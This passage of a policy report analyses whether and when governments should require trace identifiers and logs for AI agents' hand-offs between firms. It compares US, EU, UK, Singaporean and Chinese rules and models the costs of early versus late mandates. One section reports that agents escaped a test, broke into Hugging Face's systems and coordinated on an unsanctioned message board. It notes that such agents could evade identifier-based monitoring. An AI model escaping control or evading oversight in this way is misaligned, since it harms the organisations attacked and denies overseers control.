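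NIST's own programmes are voluntary. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' identities. In a related paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a demonstration project that would link logged actions to particular agents, and agents to the people they act for. They also ask how firms could make the logs tamper-proof. At first, though, the project would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, and its candidate standards include MCP but not A2A. It would therefore start inside single firms, where agents are easiest to observe.

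The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that in November, nine months after the paper's release, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still inviting comments and had not produced a project description. The 180 days in Warner's bill look optimistic by comparison, although a legal deadline might speed up the process.

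*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, explains some of the difficulty. Based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, it describes logs scattered across separate systems, agent identifiers that are neither standardised nor mature, and firms with little incentive to share information. The report imposes no duties.

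The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its logging duties haven't started. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the firms that supply or use them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The duties depend on what a system is used for, such as hiring or access to essential services, rather than on whether it is an agent. They were due to begin in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the delay was meant to ensure that technical standards are ready before enforcement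 begins.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, is still collecting evidence. In October, it opened a six-week consultation to inform guidance and a statutory code (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The questions cover tamper-evident logs and six-part agent identifiers (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). In November, the ICO and three other regulators told ministers that existing law already applies to personal agents, according to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*.

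Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises firms to limit what their agents can access, give them identities that can be traced to someone responsible, and monitor them in use. China has binding rules, but they are more general. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Rules in force since September 2025 also require labels on AI-generated content, including hidden labels that identify the provider. Neither the law nor the labelling rules require an agent to tell another agent who authorised a task.

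Ana's booking shows how little these measures would change for now:

| Measure | Binding in December 2026? | Likely effect on the records of Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | No, still a bill | Each agent records its actions, if her assistant works through a large platform |
| NIST's agent programmes | No | Each firm may link its own logs to its own agents |
| EU AI Act | Logging duties start in December 2027 | Probably none, since booking a hotel isn't a high-risk use |
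| Singapore's framework | No | Each firm may identify and monitor its own agent |
| China's log and label rules | Yes, in China | Six months of network logs, with no shared trace number |

### Five ways to time a mandate

A government could now require basic records in every new agent system. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) argues more generally for acting early, because Congress may otherwise "spend the next decade scrambling to catch up". The trading audit trail supports this argument. The SEC gave up on a common order number because thousands of brokers had already built systems without one, whereas most organisations don't yet depend on communication between their agents and other people's.

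The 1994 US wiretap law shows the risk of an immediate mandate, because it covered new equipment before there was a standard to build to. The EU has just postponed its logging duties to avoid a similar problem. An immediate mandate for agent records needs either a finished standard or requirements basic enough for firms to meet without one.

The rule could also apply only above some threshold, such as a number of users or an amount of money moved, or only in critical sectors. This would spare small firms the fixed costs that burdened internet telephone companies. It would also let a regulator learn from a limited group first, as Chrome did by starting certificate logging with a single class of certificate.

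Thresholds work badly for chains of firms, however. If firm B is too small to be covered, the records linking firms A and C may be missing. A threshold based on users also takes effect only once a system has many of them, when the system is expensive to change. The amount of money an agent may spend is probably a better test, because it can apply to a single transaction from the first day. Warner's threshold is based on the size of the platform, so a small provider's agent would be covered on a large shopping site, but two small firms' agents dealing directly with each other might not be.

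Regulators could instead exempt existing systems until their owners replace them. This worked very well for website certificates, which soon expired, but much less well for landline telephone switches, which last far longer.

For agents, the result would depend on what counts as a replacement. The wiretap law's wording on upgrades left this unclear for years. A firm might change the model behind its purchasing agent every few months and argue that it is still the same system. A fixed end date for the exemption would avoid this dispute.

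Voluntary standards and purchasing rules can start sooner than a law and are easier to correct. Pillsbury, a law firm, observes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of banks. A government that buys agents can require trace numbers in its contracts without regulating anyone else. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions also told NIST that firms need durable logs to reconstruct failures and assign responsibility.

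Routing security shows that voluntary measures can spread quite widely, though slowly and unevenly. Trace numbers could be adopted less widely, as QUIC's optional delay signal was, because both mainly help parties other than those who adopt them.

Firms don't always adopt good practice, even when it would benefit them. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that existing standards can already give an agent its own short-lived credentials, but people commonly hand over their own passwords or fixed keys because that gets the agent working fastest. The paper predicts that consumers will keep doing this unless the secure method is also the easy one. A government purchasing rule can't do much about this because it doesn't apply to consumers.

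The last option is to wait for evidence of harm. Internet operators who waited got a simpler and more practical design than the one from 1997, and the US government would have wasted less money by converting fewer old landline switches. Existing law still applies in the meantime, as the British regulators stress. The main case against waiting is the break-in at DigiNotar, which harmed people in Iran before browser makers required public logs.

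Anyone who prefers to wait to require records should say in advance what evidence would change their mind. A useful test would be the number of disputes that nobody could resolve because records were missing or didn't match. Harm in general can't be the test, because surveyed firms already report many incidents involving agents. Nobody publishes a count of unresolved disputes, but regulators could ask payment companies for one now with little effort.

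### How agents differ from the historical cases

Agent software should be easier to change than telephone switches. Engineers can update it without visiting a site, firms often replace it within months, and MCP's maintainers changed a basic part of their protocol while traffic was growing fast. Coding agents could also write much of the software for a retrofit, and telephone companies had no such tools in 1994.

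But the connections may outlast the agents. The bakery could change its model three times while keeping the same link to the mill's ordering system, the same account numbers and the same contract. Trace numbers and permissions are sent over that link, so replacing the model doesn't necessarily add them. The banks that kept relying on an old encryption method show that software practices can also last for years.

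A few organisations also have considerable influence. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after both MCP and A2A, and a handful of companies supply the leading models. The foundation can add a required field to a specification, but it can't stop two firms from using an older version or leaving the field blank. Unlike Chrome, it can't refuse a connection.

The nearest equivalents for agents are probably the companies whose services agents need, such as payment processors, large shops and makers of phone operating systems. A payment company could refuse any order without a valid delegation chain, and might want to if disputed payments cost it money. But it would have no influence over agents that exchange information or edit files without buying anything, and people can run openly published models on their own computers without any supplier's permission.

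Other differences make waiting more dangerous. Agents' use of tools grew much faster in 2026 than trading or telephone traffic did in the earlier cases. If communication between organisations grows as quickly, each month of delay will add many more links to convert. Links could also multiply faster than firms, since ten times as many firms means about a hundred times as many possible pairs.

The firms are also in many countries. Congress could give orders to US telephone companies, and agreeing on a standard still took years. If the US made a rule for agents, foreign agents would still send American firms requests without the required fields. The firms could reject those requests and lose business, or accept them and leave gaps in the record, much as networks still have to accept unsigned routes.

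Unlike a telephone switch, agents can also evade monitoring on their own. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that agents had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose they were (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. METR, an AI evaluation group, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

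Mandatory identifiers might not have saved those five days, because an agent that gets in through a security flaw doesn't have to identify itself, and a field in A2A messages doesn't record anything about a message board outside A2A. The incident is stronger evidence for monitoring inside the firms that run agents. It still helped Warner's bill, which he introduced on the day OpenAI came forward, citing the attack to promote it. He had published the draft more than two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the proposal came before the accident.

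### Which assumption decides the answer

The cost rule from earlier in the report can show which of these differences matters most. In the rule, p is the chance that records prove necessary, m is the chance that the early design is useless, L is the cost of installing late, and H is the harm that goes unseen until then. No one has measured any of these for agents, so the values below are assumptions. In each row, early installation costs 10 and p is 0.6.

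| Assumed situation | L | H | m | Install early | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software is easy to update through a few control points | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 9 |
| Agents spread to many firms and countries | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| Agents spread, and the early standard is soon out of date | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 34 | 30 |

The first two rows differ in how much use spreads before the retrofit, and that difference is enough to reverse whether early installation is cheaper. The result reverses again in the third row, where the early design is more likely to fail. In a spread-out market, early installation is cheaper only if the early design's chance of failure is below two thirds.

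Much of the public argument is about p, the probability that agents will cause enough trouble to need such records. With these values, p matters mainly in the second row, where waiting becomes cheaper if p falls below 0.4. Even if records were certain to be needed, waiting would still be cheaper in the first row, at 15 compared with 17.5, and the third row would be a tie at 50.

A high value for m is easy to defend. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who think that AI standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". That seems right for rules about how to judge an agent's reasoning or what content to keep, but less obviously right for a field identifying the firm that sent a message. Treating the whole record as a single design that succeeds or fails hides this useful distinction.

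### A split mandate

A split mandate would require identifiers and hand-off details early and leave most other decisions until people had some experience. Each message that passes a task between organisations would include a trace number, an identifier for the agent and its operator, a reference to the previous hand-off, the permission that applies and the time, and both organisations would keep this information. Later rules would cover storing the full content of messages, and who may read the records and for what purpose.

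Fields such as the trace number should be required before content logging, because no firm can add them alone. If firm B never passed on the trace number in 2026, nobody can reliably insert it into firm C's records in 2028. Firm B can start logging content later without asking anyone. Content also does more harm than the fields if it leaks, and it is less clear how much of it is needed.

The fields need little storage. If they take 300 bytes for each hand-off, a million bookings a day with three hand-offs each would produce 0.9 gigabytes a day. The European rule on labelling algorithmic orders is a fair precedent because it also added only a short code to existing messages.

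The costs in the third row can be divided between the two parts, again with assumed values and with p at 0.6:

| Part | Early cost | L | H | m | Install early | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and hand-off fields | 2 | 25 | 5 | 0.4 | 9.2 | 18 |
| Content logs and access rules | 8 | 15 | 5 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 12 |

The total cost is 21.2 if the fields are installed early and the rest waits, 28 if both are installed early, and 30 if both wait. The figure for installing both early is lower than the 34 in the previous table because a failure of the content rules no longer means replacing the fields. The fields may prevent no harm until there is content to go with them. If so, all the harm moves to the second row, and the total for installing only the fields early rises to 23, which is still the lowest.

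The result depends heavily on the assumption that the fields are expensive to add later. If their late cost and unseen harm totaled less than about 5.6 instead of 30, waiting would be cheaper for them too. Payment companies might be able to add the fields as quickly as Google moved to certificate logging. Still, they would have to act before firms had built many links, and the earlier records would stay incomplete.

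Fields and content can't always be separated cleanly. Ana's €400 limit is part of the permission an auditor needs to see, but she would rather not show it to the travel agent. A reference to a permission stored elsewhere would help, but the first rule would then also have to require whoever stores the permission to keep it.

Bare identifiers can expose people too. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a third party might identify a user from timestamps and details of the agent's activities, even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. Someone who stole hand-off records could use them much as the investigators in Greece used call data. Using a new identifier for each job would reduce this danger but make it harder to notice that the same agent had cheated fifty customers.

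For that reason, some access rules must apply from the start. A split mandate that postponed every safeguard would repeat Vodafone Greece's mistake. The mandate should leave the records with the firms that made them, rather than in a central database, and require a log of everyone who looks them up.

Some firms would comply in form only, since they could fill a field with a made-up number. Similarly, many networks that sign their own internet routes still don't reject false ones. The rule therefore has to require someone to check the records, most plausibly the firm that receives a request. Small operators are a harder problem because, under the draft AI AGENT Act, even a person who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider and would have to register with the FTC. A split mandate could exempt such people from registering and provide free software that fills in the fields, as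 common toolkits already do for trace numbers.

The calculation addresses lock-in less well than it does the other objections. With the values above, installing the fields early would be cheaper even if the chance of a useless design were as high as eight in nine, but the rule assumes that everyone can simply replace a bad design later. A poor identifier could survive because thousands of firms had built on it. The first version should therefore contain as few fields as possible, plus a version number and reserved space, so that a firm can add to it without breaking older links.

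Politics could also disrupt the second half, the rules on content and access. Legislators may never return to these rules, or they may return after a scandal and demand far more than anyone had planned, which would be easy with the identifiers already in place. Setting a review date in the original law would help get legislators to return, but it would do little to limit what they demand.

These objections are weakest where agents spend money. The receiving firm already checks the request, both sides already keep some records for accounting, and the customer can see when something goes wrong. A regulator could test the fields with a few payment companies, then require records for payments above a small amount. If the records helped resolve disputes, the regulator could extend the rule to other hand-offs. If they didn't, the companies would have to remove a few unused fields, but they would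 have no archive of private messages to protect.
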